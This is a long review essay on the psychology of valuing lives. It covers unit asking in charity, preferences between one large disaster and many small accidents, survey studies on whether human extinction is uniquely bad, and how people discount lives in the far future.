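Psychologists have tried to help charities get donors to respond to the number of people in need. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) first asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This method greatly increased donations to the group, in both real and imagined fund-raisers. Their explanation is that donors ignore numbers at first but want to be consistent once they have put a figure on one person.

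Later results are more mixed. In *Unit Asking*, a replication, Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) found that the method raised donations for children, animals and the environment. The behavioural science blog Data Colada reports two further replications with smaller effects than the original. In the original experiment, donors gave roughly as much for one child as for 20, but in these two they gave more for 20 even without prompting. Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as policymakers allocating help to local aid projects. In the first two of their three studies, unit asking made participants less motivated to help.

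A method can also raise donations without making them depend on the number of people helped. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tried to produce that dependence by asking about steadily larger groups until they reached the full number. In four studies with 2,045 participants, they found no evidence that people would give more to larger groups. Answering a question about one person raised the final amount, but the size of the group made no further difference. In a fifth study, which used contingent valuation instead of donations, the valuations of 537 participants did depend on scope, whichever way the researchers asked. Donors may have a sum in mind for charity, as households may have for the environment, and raising that sum does not show how much better they think it is to save 200 people than 20.

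### One disaster or many small accidents?

Researchers can test more directly whether the hundredth death matters as much as the first. They offer people a choice between a small chance of one large disaster and a larger chance of small accidents, where both options have the same expected number of deaths. If every death is equally bad, one certain death is as bad as a 1% chance of 100 deaths. People who prefer to avoid the large disaster are called *catastrophe averse*, and people who would rather risk it are called *catastrophe accepting*.

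Many government agencies give extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once because they assume the public is averse to them. Rheinberger and Treich's 2016 review of surveys, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found mostly the opposite. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 point to acceptance of such accidents, three point to aversion and three are mixed. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% agreed, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a 1984 study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing the number of accidents that kill one person to reducing the number that kill 300.

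To turn such choices into weights, let the badness of d deaths be d^γ, where γ is 1 if all deaths count equally and less than 1 if later deaths count for less. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) studied how people trade the frequency of fatal accidents against their size. One of his experiments, on road accidents, gave a γ of 0.84. If that curve holds up to 100 deaths, the hundredth counts for about 40% as much as the first, and a 1% chance of 100 deaths is about half as bad as one certain death. But his road scenarios involved only one to six deaths a year, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data.

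The review's tally also needs care. Rheinberger and Treich count the work of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues as evidence of acceptance, though its participants never chose between a large disaster and small accidents with equal expected deaths. In another entry, by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 52 of 53 people preferred giving all 100 residents of an island a 10% risk of death to giving half of them a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. Equal risks make the death toll only slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96, so the participants were surely responding to fairness. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

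Someone can also prefer a single large accident without thinking that its later victims matter less. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a defect. Each person's risk is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Respondents in Rheinberger's study instead said they would hold the authorities accountable for a series of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck. People may also find a shared risk less alarming. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) cites evidence that people are less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the risk is described as affecting their whole community.

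Wording can reverse the preference. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options described lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain programme, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later included both descriptions in every option, and 43% chose the certain programme. A curve based on either wording alone is therefore weak evidence of a settled view of how badness grows with the number of deaths.

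Each of the three results that show aversion is unusual in some way. One comes from 22 senior French officials, some of whom had public safety duties, and another from a survey about nuclear accidents, which people particularly dread. The third comes from an experiment in which 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to spare 100 people a 1% risk each. When Keller and Sarin repeated it, 42 of 53 preferred to let the 100 people face the risk.

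Outside these surveys, people often react more strongly to large disasters. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* describes a stronger reaction to an event that kills 100 people at once than to one that kills ten a year for a decade. That can be reasonable, because the slower deaths leave people more time to live. If ten people die at the start of each year, the victims live 450 more years in total than if all 100 had died at the start of the decade. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues ran seven experiments with 841 people in a simulated world. A single large disaster made participants keener to leave the affected region than repeated small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. But people move away from danger mostly to protect themselves, whereas the surveys asked what a government should do for others, so both sets of results can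 be right.

### From hundreds of deaths to billions of lives

Bounded values about population imply the opposite of numbing, so numbing is not evidence for them. If each additional living person adds less value than the one before, then each death is a greater loss than the last as the population shrinks. The effect is small on the saturating curve from earlier, if the world has 8 billion people and value reaches half its limit at 1 billion. The hundredth death in a disaster is then worse than the first by only about two parts in a hundred million, and the 200-millionth is worse by only about 5%. A person with these values would be very slightly catastrophe averse, but in any survey about a few hundred deaths she would be indistinguishable from someone who simply adds up lives.

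Most of the choices in Rheinberger and Treich's review put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake. The largest-scale choice comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. Sunstein thinks the second problem deserves priority, but Rheinberger and Treich list the responses as catastrophe accepting. Sunstein suspects that people often neglect very unlikely harms. If someone rounds one in a million down to zero, their choice doesn't show how they value 200 million lives.

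The victims in all these experiments are also people who already exist, in a refugee camp or on an underground train, and would die if nobody helped. The extra people in a very large future would lose nothing if that future never came about, because they would never exist. Someone could count each of 250,000 refugees equally and still see little reason to prefer a galaxy of happy people to a single planet of them.

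## How much worse than near-extinction do people think extinction is?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separated these two losses by comparing three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. He believed that most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater". His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would prevent almost all of its possible history.

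Parfit expected two very different groups to share his view. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction destroys nearly all possible happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care most about the highest achievements in science, art and justice, could agree because those achievements probably lie in future centuries. In later work he still thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, but he granted that we may doubt whether anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

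Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make the comparison. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. A participant finds extinction *uniquely bad* if they judge the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

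In a first survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78% said human extinction is bad. When asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, participants gave an average answer of 6.01 out of 7. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

### Zebras, sterility and utopia

The main study had 1,251 British participants from the online survey platform Prolific. Each read one of five versions of the three outcomes. The control version said only that there was no catastrophe, that a catastrophe killed 80% of people, or that it killed 100%. Two versions were meant to weaken participants' focus on the victims. In one, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, and in the other, it left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The fourth version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences,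 and said that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct, even after a catastrophe that killed many people. In the fifth, humanity lived for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression, either with no catastrophe or after the survivors of one recovered.

Schubert and colleagues first asked participants to rank the three outcomes. Only those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last went on to judge which step between outcomes was larger. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the number of people in each group and, among those with the expected ranking, how many found extinction uniquely bad.

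| Version | British group | Extinction uniquely bad | American group | Extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 257 | 50 of 213 (23%) | 164 | 27 of 144 (19%) |
| Zebras | 246 | 98 of 221 (44%) | 172 | 55 of 159 (35%) |
| Sterilisation | 252 | 97 of 208 (47%) | 167 | 44 of 153 (29%) |
| Long-term reminder | 248 | 97 of 193 (50%) | 177 | 58 of 147 (39%) |
| Utopia | 248 | 165 of 215 (77%) | 175 | 105 of 157 (67%) |

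Parfit was right about most people, at least when they read the bare comparison. All four changes raised the share who disagreed with the majority, and utopia raised it most. Only the sterilisation effect did not clearly replicate. Sterilisation doubled the share among British participants but raised it by only ten percentage points among Americans, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

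Another 196 participants, students at the University of Oxford, saw either the control version or the utopia version. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 65 (37%) found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, compared with 63 of 82 (77%) in the utopia version.

The Oxford figures leave out participants who did not rank the outcomes as expected, including 34 of the 99 students who read the control version. In the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) attributed such answers to the puzzling responses that online surveys always attract. That may explain one participant in ten, but a third of a group of Oxford students seems too many. Some of them may have thought near-extinction worse than extinction because of what the survivors would go through. If we count everyone who gave another ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the Oxford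 shares become 24% and 65%, and the British ones 19% and 67%, so the utopia still has a large effect.

Two of the test statistics printed for the British study also don't match its counts, but the errors understate the effects. The counts give a chi-squared value of about 20 for the zebra condition, not the printed 8.82, and about 119 for the utopia condition, not the printed 30.30.

### Why did the answers change?

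Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who read the bare comparison focus on immediate death and suffering and neglect the long term. The reminder provides the most direct evidence for neglect, since it mostly contained points participants could have worked out for themselves. But it also made the hoped-for answer fairly easy to guess, because it had instructions in bold type on what to consider and included only considerations that count against extinction. Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first step.

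The zebra result can be interpreted in more than one way. People may feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, as Schubert and colleagues intended. But a participant who finds the extinction of zebras uniquely bad may simply want the world to have zebras in it, and a modest number would be enough for that. She is probably not thinking of the happiness of trillions of future zebras.

If 80% of people become sterile, the remaining 20% can still raise a new generation, but if everyone does, the last people alive will grow old with nobody younger to care for them. Going from 80% to 100% therefore does extra harm to people who already exist, and some participants may have had this in mind instead of the lost future.

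The utopia was a future better than today "in every conceivable way". Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and doubted that quite as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if the description were weaker. The description of extinction was also stronger, adding that all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever, which matters to people who care about achievement as well as those who care about happiness. About a quarter of the British participants still thought the first step was larger, even though both outcomes it compared now ended in the same utopia, one of them after a terrible catastrophe and a recovery.

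Schubert and colleagues also gave the test to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited them mainly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, as did 35 of 37 in the utopia version. The distinction being tested evidently matters to people who work on existential risk. But many of them must have already met Parfit's argument, so we can't tell whether they chose the cause because they held this judgment or formed the judgment after taking up the cause.

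Across all versions, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The relationship is weak. The odds ratio was 1.2 in the American sample and apparently 1.16 in the British one, where the paper prints 1.6 but the coefficient next to it implies 1.16. An odds ratio of 1.16 would raise a 23% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad to about 26%. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, but a correlation with puzzle scores cannot establish that. Whether reflection would make the judgment more authoritative is a separate question.

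The experiments show that a few extra sentences can raise the share of participants who judge extinction uniquely bad from one in four to three in four. They do not show individuals changing their minds, because each participant saw only one version. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert accordingly describes the public's views as possibly "relatively unstable" and notes that most people have not thought about the subject much.

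### How much must the future matter?

A large second step in this test does not show that people hold aggregative values, even though only that step eliminates a vast number of future lives. In a world of 8 billion people, the lesser catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths will find the first step four times as large as the second.

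Now let F be the badness of losing humanity's future, measured as the number of present deaths that a participant would consider equally bad. If humanity is certain to recover from the lesser catastrophe, only the second step includes F. She finds extinction uniquely bad when

1.6 billion + F > 6.4 billion,

which means that F must be greater than 4.8 billion. With Parfit's figure of 99%, it would have to be greater than 7.84 billion, so the change to 80% made it easier to find extinction uniquely bad.

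A participant with linear values will normally pass this threshold easily. Suppose she accepts Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and thinks the absence of each is only a thousandth as bad as a present death. Then F is 10¹³, about 2,000 times the threshold. But a participant with bounded values can pass it too. She might believe that no future, however large, could be worth more than 10 billion present lives, and value the future she expects at 9 billion. She would then give the same answer as the first participant, although they disagree enormously about how much is at stake.

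A ceiling on value can make extinction stand out even more. Imagine someone for whom a death matters only because it leaves one fewer life in the future, and who expects 10¹⁶ lives if all goes well. If her values are linear, the second step, from near-extinction to extinction, is about 1.6 million times as large as the first, the loss of 6.4 billion lives. Suppose instead that value follows the saturating curve and reaches half its limit at 100 billion lives. Losing 6.4 billion lives then makes almost no difference, because total value stays very close to the limit, whereas extinction removes nearly all of it. The second step is now about 160 billion times as large as the first.

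Nor does choosing the first step show that a person cares little about the future. She may doubt that humanity would recover after losing 80% of its members. Let r be the probability that it would, and assume that without a catastrophe it would certainly have survived. On average the first step then costs (1 − r)F of the future and the second costs the remaining rF. Extinction is uniquely bad only if

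(2r − 1)F > 4.8 billion.

If r is one half or less, no F is large enough to make the second step the greater loss. A strict totalist who expected a ruined civilisation to die out anyway would say the first step is worse, because most of the future would already be lost after it.

Participants in the control version were told nothing about recovery, those in the reminder version were told it was possible, and those in the utopia version were told it was certain. Part of the rise from 23% to 50% to 77% could therefore come from changed beliefs about what follows a catastrophe. In his talk, Schubert named doubts about recovery and low expectations of the future as possible explanations. The 183 Americans in the first survey expected the future to be only slightly better than the present (4.48 on a scale where 4 meant equally good), and participants in another preliminary study expected it to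 be slightly worse. Someone who expects the coming centuries to be mediocre may put a much lower figure on F than a participant who reads about utopia, even if they have the same values.

The question's wording also limits the test, because participants say only which step is larger, not by how much. Someone who thinks the second step is 1% larger gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a million times larger. To learn how the judged badness of extinction changes with the size of the future it destroys, researchers would have to vary that size. The utopia version made the future both long and happy, so it cannot show which of these affected people's answers.

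Some evidence suggests that people care about humanity's survival for reasons other than the number of happy lives it would make possible. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people prefer a long history with fewer people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. They interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue, beyond any concern for welfare. Someone with this wish could find extinction uniquely bad without thinking that a humanity of trillions would be much better than one of a million.

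### Agreeing that extinction comes first, then ranking it sixth

If people thought extinction was vastly worse than any other disaster, we might expect them to prioritize preventing it over nearly everything else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that examined this, four in the United States and one in China. In the three studies where participants were asked whether extinction within a century would be good or bad, 66% to 70% said bad, up to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. The reasons for thinking it bad that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress resembles what mattered to Parfit's second group, and it need not grow in proportion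 to population.

Of 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Their median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on it, compared with the 2% they thought it spends now. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32. It ranked below healthcare (2.63), poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18), and law and order (5.05), and above transport (5.86) and car crashes (6.67).

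Participants disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.73, the largest of the eight. If its rankings had been spread evenly from first to eighth, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3, so many participants must have placed it near the top or near the bottom.

Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. People can also easily agree that one worthy cause should come first when they aren't considering any others. The same difference between separate and joint evaluation appeared with ice cream and medical research, but here the comparison made the larger stake seem less important.

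People could rank extinction below homelessness and still think it is worse, because their priorities also depend on how likely a harm is and what anyone can do about it. Of the 185 Americans, 92.4% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some may consider the possible reduction too small to justify heavy spending, or may doubt that anyone knows which measures would work. Others may put relieving present suffering first, or give less weight to people in the far future.

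Participants considered extinction a real possibility. Their median estimate of its probability over roughly the next century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. Coleman and colleagues caution that such estimates could depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study by other researchers, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

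Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Of the American participants, 71.4% gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that preventing extinction should not yet be the top priority. Yet 62.7% of the same sample had agreed that it should be. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of them must have given inconsistent answers.

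### One city and the whole world

A threshold of 30% is hard to interpret without a comparison, which Coleman and colleagues provided in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They used a version of unit asking, a method psychologists have tried on charity donors. About half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be for reducing it to become society's very highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole of humanity. The median answer was 20% among those who had not seen the city question and 9.5% among those who had.

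If participants had weighed deaths in proportion to their number, their median threshold for humanity would have been much lower. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If a risk deserves top priority once its expected deaths (its probability times the number of people who would die) reach a fixed level, the threshold for humanity should be 8,000 times lower than the threshold for the city. A participant who says 10% for the city should then say 0.00125% for humanity, or one chance in 80,000. Even a participant who says 100% for the city, so that only a disaster sure to happen would qualify, should say no more than 0.0125% for humanity. The actual median of 9.5% is 760 times as high as that.

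We can also express the result as an elasticity, as with the payments for birds and coastlines. The median answer for the city cannot have been above 100%, which is about 10.5 times the median for humanity. Perceived importance therefore rose at most about 10.5 times for 8,000 times as many deaths, which implies an elasticity of about 0.26 or less. That is below even the 0.32 that a team including Slovic estimated for people's perception of war deaths.

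Bounded values about the future cannot explain why the participants' answers are so high. The proportional threshold of one in 8,000 gives no value to future generations, and giving them any would lower it. It falls to one in 18,000 if losing the future is as bad as another 10 billion deaths, and to about one in 10 billion if each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives counts as much as a present one. The answers are therefore far too high both for someone with linear values and for someone who puts a low ceiling on the value of the future but counts present deaths in proportion.

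However, there are several reasons not to read the answers as precise statements of value. Some participants may have thought that no threat to a single city should come before everything else, but they could not say this because the scale stopped at 100%. For such a person, a threshold of 9.5% for humanity is consistent with concern proportional to expected deaths, since it corresponds to 760 million expected deaths, while even the certain destruction of a city would cause only a million.

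The format also discourages very small numbers. People who answer on a scale from 0% to 100% tend to think in whole percentages, and few would come up with 0.0125%. Many probably used 10% or 20% to mean "fairly likely". The city question may have had its effect because it helped participants grasp the scale of extinction, or because they felt they ought to give a lower number the second time, as Kahneman suspected of people who see several amounts of a good in turn.

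The meaning of "top priority" is also unclear. Society can have only one at a time, so the threshold depends on what other problems it faces. The threshold should also depend on how much of the risk we can remove and at what cost. A 1% risk that money could eliminate may deserve more attention than a 30% risk that nobody can reduce. The question asked only about the size of the risk, so participants had to make their own assumptions about these other factors.

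### Teaching people to multiply

The city question changed people's stated thresholds but not their priorities. Participants then rated how limited resources should be divided between preventing extinction and each of five current concerns, such as healthcare and education, from −3 (strongly favouring the current concern) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference well within chance. If people set priorities by comparing the probability of extinction with a threshold, halving the threshold should have shifted these ratings.

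In a study of 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues also had one group spend 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the probability of a disaster and the harm it would do, and to multiply the two. In one example, preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption was worth the cost because the eruption could kill thousands. Most (85.4%) solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the remaining questions.

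The lesson had no detectable effect on the median threshold (22% without it and 20% with it) or on priorities (−0.68 and −0.69). But it lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share of people whose threshold was higher than their estimate rose from 60.9% to 77.0%, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had expected.

Participants may have learned to multiply without seeing how to apply this to extinction, or they may already have reasoned in roughly this way. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their own averages make that doubtful. The untrained group in this study leaned towards current concerns (−0.68), while two months earlier the group that had not seen the city question leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54). Both groups were Americans recruited through Prolific and used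 the same scale. The earlier group had just considered a disaster that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while the later group had first estimated how likely extinction was. The order and wording of the questions may have changed people's priorities more than either intervention did.

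## Do people give less weight to lives in the far future?

Most of the lives that extinction would prevent are centuries or more away. Someone might put healthcare ahead of preventing extinction because she gives those lives less weight than the lives of people around her. Economists call this *discounting* and usually express it as a yearly rate. At a rate of 1%, a life saved a century from now counts for about 37% as much as one saved today, and one saved 500 years from now counts for less than 1%.

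Discounting alone can make an endless future finite in value. Suppose N people are alive at every moment from now on, and a year of good life is worth 1 before discounting. With a yearly rate of r, a year of life t years from now is worth e^(−rt), and the whole future is worth

∫₀^∞ N e^(−rt) dt = N/r.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future in which every year is like the present is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years. In Bostrom's cautious estimate, a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. Discounting at 1% reduces that future to a ten-millionth of its undiscounted value, and more than 99% of what remains comes from the first 500 years.

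This limit applies only to how much a future can gain by lasting longer. N/r doubles whenever N doubles, so a person who discounts at 1% can still value a future in proportion to the number of people alive at one time. She might think a galaxy of happy people next century would be billions of times better than a planet of them, yet see almost no extra value in either lasting a million years instead of a thousand. She would also hardly mind losing 99% of the reachable universe. Nearly all of its stars are millions of light years away, so no one could live there until millions of years from now, and she would give almost no weight to lives that far in the future.

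The formula assumes a constant population. If the population grows at a yearly rate g, the total is N/(r − g), which becomes infinite once g reaches r. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive a similar condition for a family line that discounts only for the risk of human extinction. Its expected value is finite only if that risk outweighs the growth in its numbers. But exponential growth can't continue forever, because nothing travels faster than light. The resources available to a civilisation spreading in all directions grow at most with the cube of time, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces that growth.

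### Six lives later for one life now

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991 to estimate the rate at which the public discounts future lives. Respondents chose between two pollution programmes of equal cost. In a typical version, one would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive, usually by changing the number of lives saved later. The table shows how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life now.

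| Years until the later lives are saved | Survey | Respondents | Later lives equal to one now | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | National | 475 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | National | 480 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | Maryland | 462 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | Washington, D.C. area | 528 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | Maryland | 442 | 45 | 3.8% |

Different groups of respondents heard different offers, and the more lives the later programme saved, the more people chose it. But respondents disagreed sharply. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people, while 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century.

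The implied discount rate falls as the delay grows, so no single rate fits the answers. At a constant 3.8%, the whole future would be worth about 26 years of the present. Cropper and colleagues found that a curve on which the rate is inversely proportional to the delay fit the longer delays better than a straight-line decline. On that curve, a life saved T years from now counts for 1/T^γ as much as a life saved now, with an average γ of about 0.8.

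With γ below 1, an endless future has infinite value, even though each later life counts for less than the one before. Like the sum of Parfit's series of a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes any number, but it grows very slowly. A billion years with a constant population would be worth about as much as 310 years valued as highly as the present, and a future a thousand times longer would be worth only about four times as much as that. These figures extend the curve far beyond the survey's 100 years, but they show that people can discount heavily without limiting the value of a longer future.

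### Why choose the earlier programme?

A respondent who would rather save 100 people now than 200 in 25 years may still think that all 300 lives matter equally. She may doubt that the later programme will work. If she gives it a 40% chance of surviving changes of government and budget cuts, it saves 80 people on average, fewer than the 100 she can save today. Or she may expect better medicine to save 150 of the 200 anyway, so the programme would save only 50 more. She is giving less weight to later lives only if she still prefers to save the 100 after setting both thoughts aside.

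Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose the earlier programme why they did so. In the Washington poll, 31.3% said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15.4% said the future is uncertain. Another 31.7% said one should live day by day, the reason closest to caring less about later lives. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who mentioned technology may not have answered the intended question.

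The wording may also have encouraged doubt. The first question in Maryland put the number of deaths from pollution in the later year at 200. In the follow-up, as printed, the number of people saved in that year could then be in the thousands, with no change to the stated death toll.

Self-interest explains only part of the preference for saving lives sooner. About 40% of respondents in the national survey said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were not significantly more likely than others to choose the earlier programme. Respondents with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher for delays of 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young.

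Psychologists have mostly studied how people respond to distance in time and between persons. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) argue that this research has neglected uncertainty as a reason for favouring the present. The omission matters because uncertainty and indifference can produce the same discount rate but have opposite implications for reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose each year contains the same amount of life, N, and the risk of extinction is M per year, forever. Someone who cares equally about all lives values the future at N/M, the amount of life she expects it to contain. If M is 0.1%, halving it raises that value from 1,000 years of the present to 2,000. Someone who also discounts later lives at a rate r of 1% per year values the future at N/(r + M), so the same reduction raises its value only from about 91 years to 95.

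Growiec and Prettner conclude, more paradoxically, that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it. The formula N/M partly supports this, because halving a yearly risk of 1% adds only 100 years to humanity's expected survival. But in their model the risk stays constant forever. If humanity faced a dangerous century followed by a much safer era, the people who took the danger seriously would have the most to gain from surviving it.

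Expecting future people to be better off can justify counting later money for less, but it does not similarly justify counting later lives for less. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting an outcome because it provides less utility from discounting future utility itself. A hundred dollars does less good for someone who is already rich, so it will do less good later if people grow wealthier. But if future people are richer and healthier, saving one of them may do more good than saving someone today.

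Frederick also separates a person's own future utility from that of people who will be alive later. Much of the research on impatience, including the experiments in which children wait for a second marshmallow, concerns a person's own future utility. It doesn't show how people value the lives of others in the next century.

### Asking the question in other ways

The high rates in Cropper and colleagues' surveys may be largely due to how the questions were asked. In a survey of 401 people published in 2003, Frederick compared several ways of asking about lives saved now and later. The answers varied widely, and with many of the formats, people showed no preference for current generations over future ones.

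In Frederick's survey, people discounted future lives less when they answered by *matching* than when they chose between two programmes. In matching, respondents name the number of later lives that would be as good to save as a given number now, so someone who thinks all lives count equally can write the same number. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) describes this comparison and explains why a choice might exaggerate discounting. Frederick suspected that people take the different numbers of present and future lives in a choice as a hint that they ought to discount, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask. Another explanation is that a choice draws attention to the delay, while matching draws attention to the amounts.

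Hardisty and colleagues tested the two methods with money and also concluded that matching puts less pressure on people to answer in a particular way. But choices better predicted whether participants smoked and whether they paid off their credit cards. That is a good reason to use choices when studying self-control, but a weak one for preferring them when measuring moral views about people not yet born, since smoking mainly harms the smoker's own future.

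We can't conclude from Frederick's results that people value all generations equally. Some question formats bring uncertainty to mind and others keep it out, so the answers differ partly because respondents are considering different things. Keeping uncertainty out makes it easier to learn how much a later life matters to people in itself. But a question that makes fairness between generations obvious could push people towards equal weight, just as a choice between unequal numbers could push them away from it. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) also point out in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* that the evidence for discounting lives comes from comparing now with a single future date, whereas many policies save lives year after year.

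### How far does moral concern extend?

Recent surveys mostly ask about concern for future generations in general. *Responsibility to future generations* reports that people in four surveys covering 34 countries care about the welfare of future generations, even if it means some sacrifice in the present. Age, gender and political ideology made almost no difference. Supplementary data from 41,899 Europeans, collected in 1988 and 2008, show agreement ranging from 25% to 79%. In one of these surveys, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, and in another they offered a checklist of reasons for tackling climate change, so some of the variation may again come from how the question was asked.

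People can care about future generations and still favour those nearer to them. In five studies with 1,652 participants, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Future-Thinking*, found that people felt greater moral obligation and concern towards people closer in time, and were more willing to help them. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, the psychologists Coleman and DeSteno report that people felt less distress at future suffering than at present suffering, and gave less to a future-oriented charity than to a present-oriented one of the same type. Imagining the future suffering more vividly narrowed the gap in empathy, in an experiment that Nautilus says had more than 1,100 participants. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects how hard it is to picture later people. Schubert and colleagues similarly attributed judgments about extinction partly to neglect of the long term.

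Some people show much less of this bias. Psychologists identify them with the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, named after the view that present and future well-being deserve equal consideration. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) note that more people agree with longtermist principles than the size of the movement suggests, although the general population still favours the present. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports six studies with 4,032 participants, focusing on people who score high on the scale. However, we cannot infer from someone's agreement with a general principle how many future lives they would consider equal to one present life.

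A survey with a longer horizon showed Americans a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and asked which belonged in their "moral circle". In a research brief carried by the Miami Herald, Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that average concern extended about 28 generations ahead, or 700 years. The average is hard to interpret because the list ended after 1,250 years. People who thought that all future people matter could tick only the generations listed, so the average could combine many people who ticked them all with many who stopped early. It is also close to the middle of the list, where the answers of people with no firm view might well average out. People who included a generation in their circle may also care far less about it than about their own.

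A survey of about 500 people, described on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, came closer to measuring weights. Respondents said whether it was better to save one person now or various numbers of people, up to a million, 500 years from now. Anyone who prefers saving one person now to saving 1,000 then is discounting at more than 1.4% a year, if they are considering only the number of lives. The researchers also asked how many lives people would have to improve in 500 years for it to be as good as improving 1,000 now. Among those who gave a whole number, about 26% of people aged 35 or over named 1,000 or fewer, compared with about 7% of younger people. Some answered 1, which literally means that improving one life in 500 years is as good as improving 1,000 today, but the researchers could not tell whether these respondents meant this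 or had misunderstood the question.

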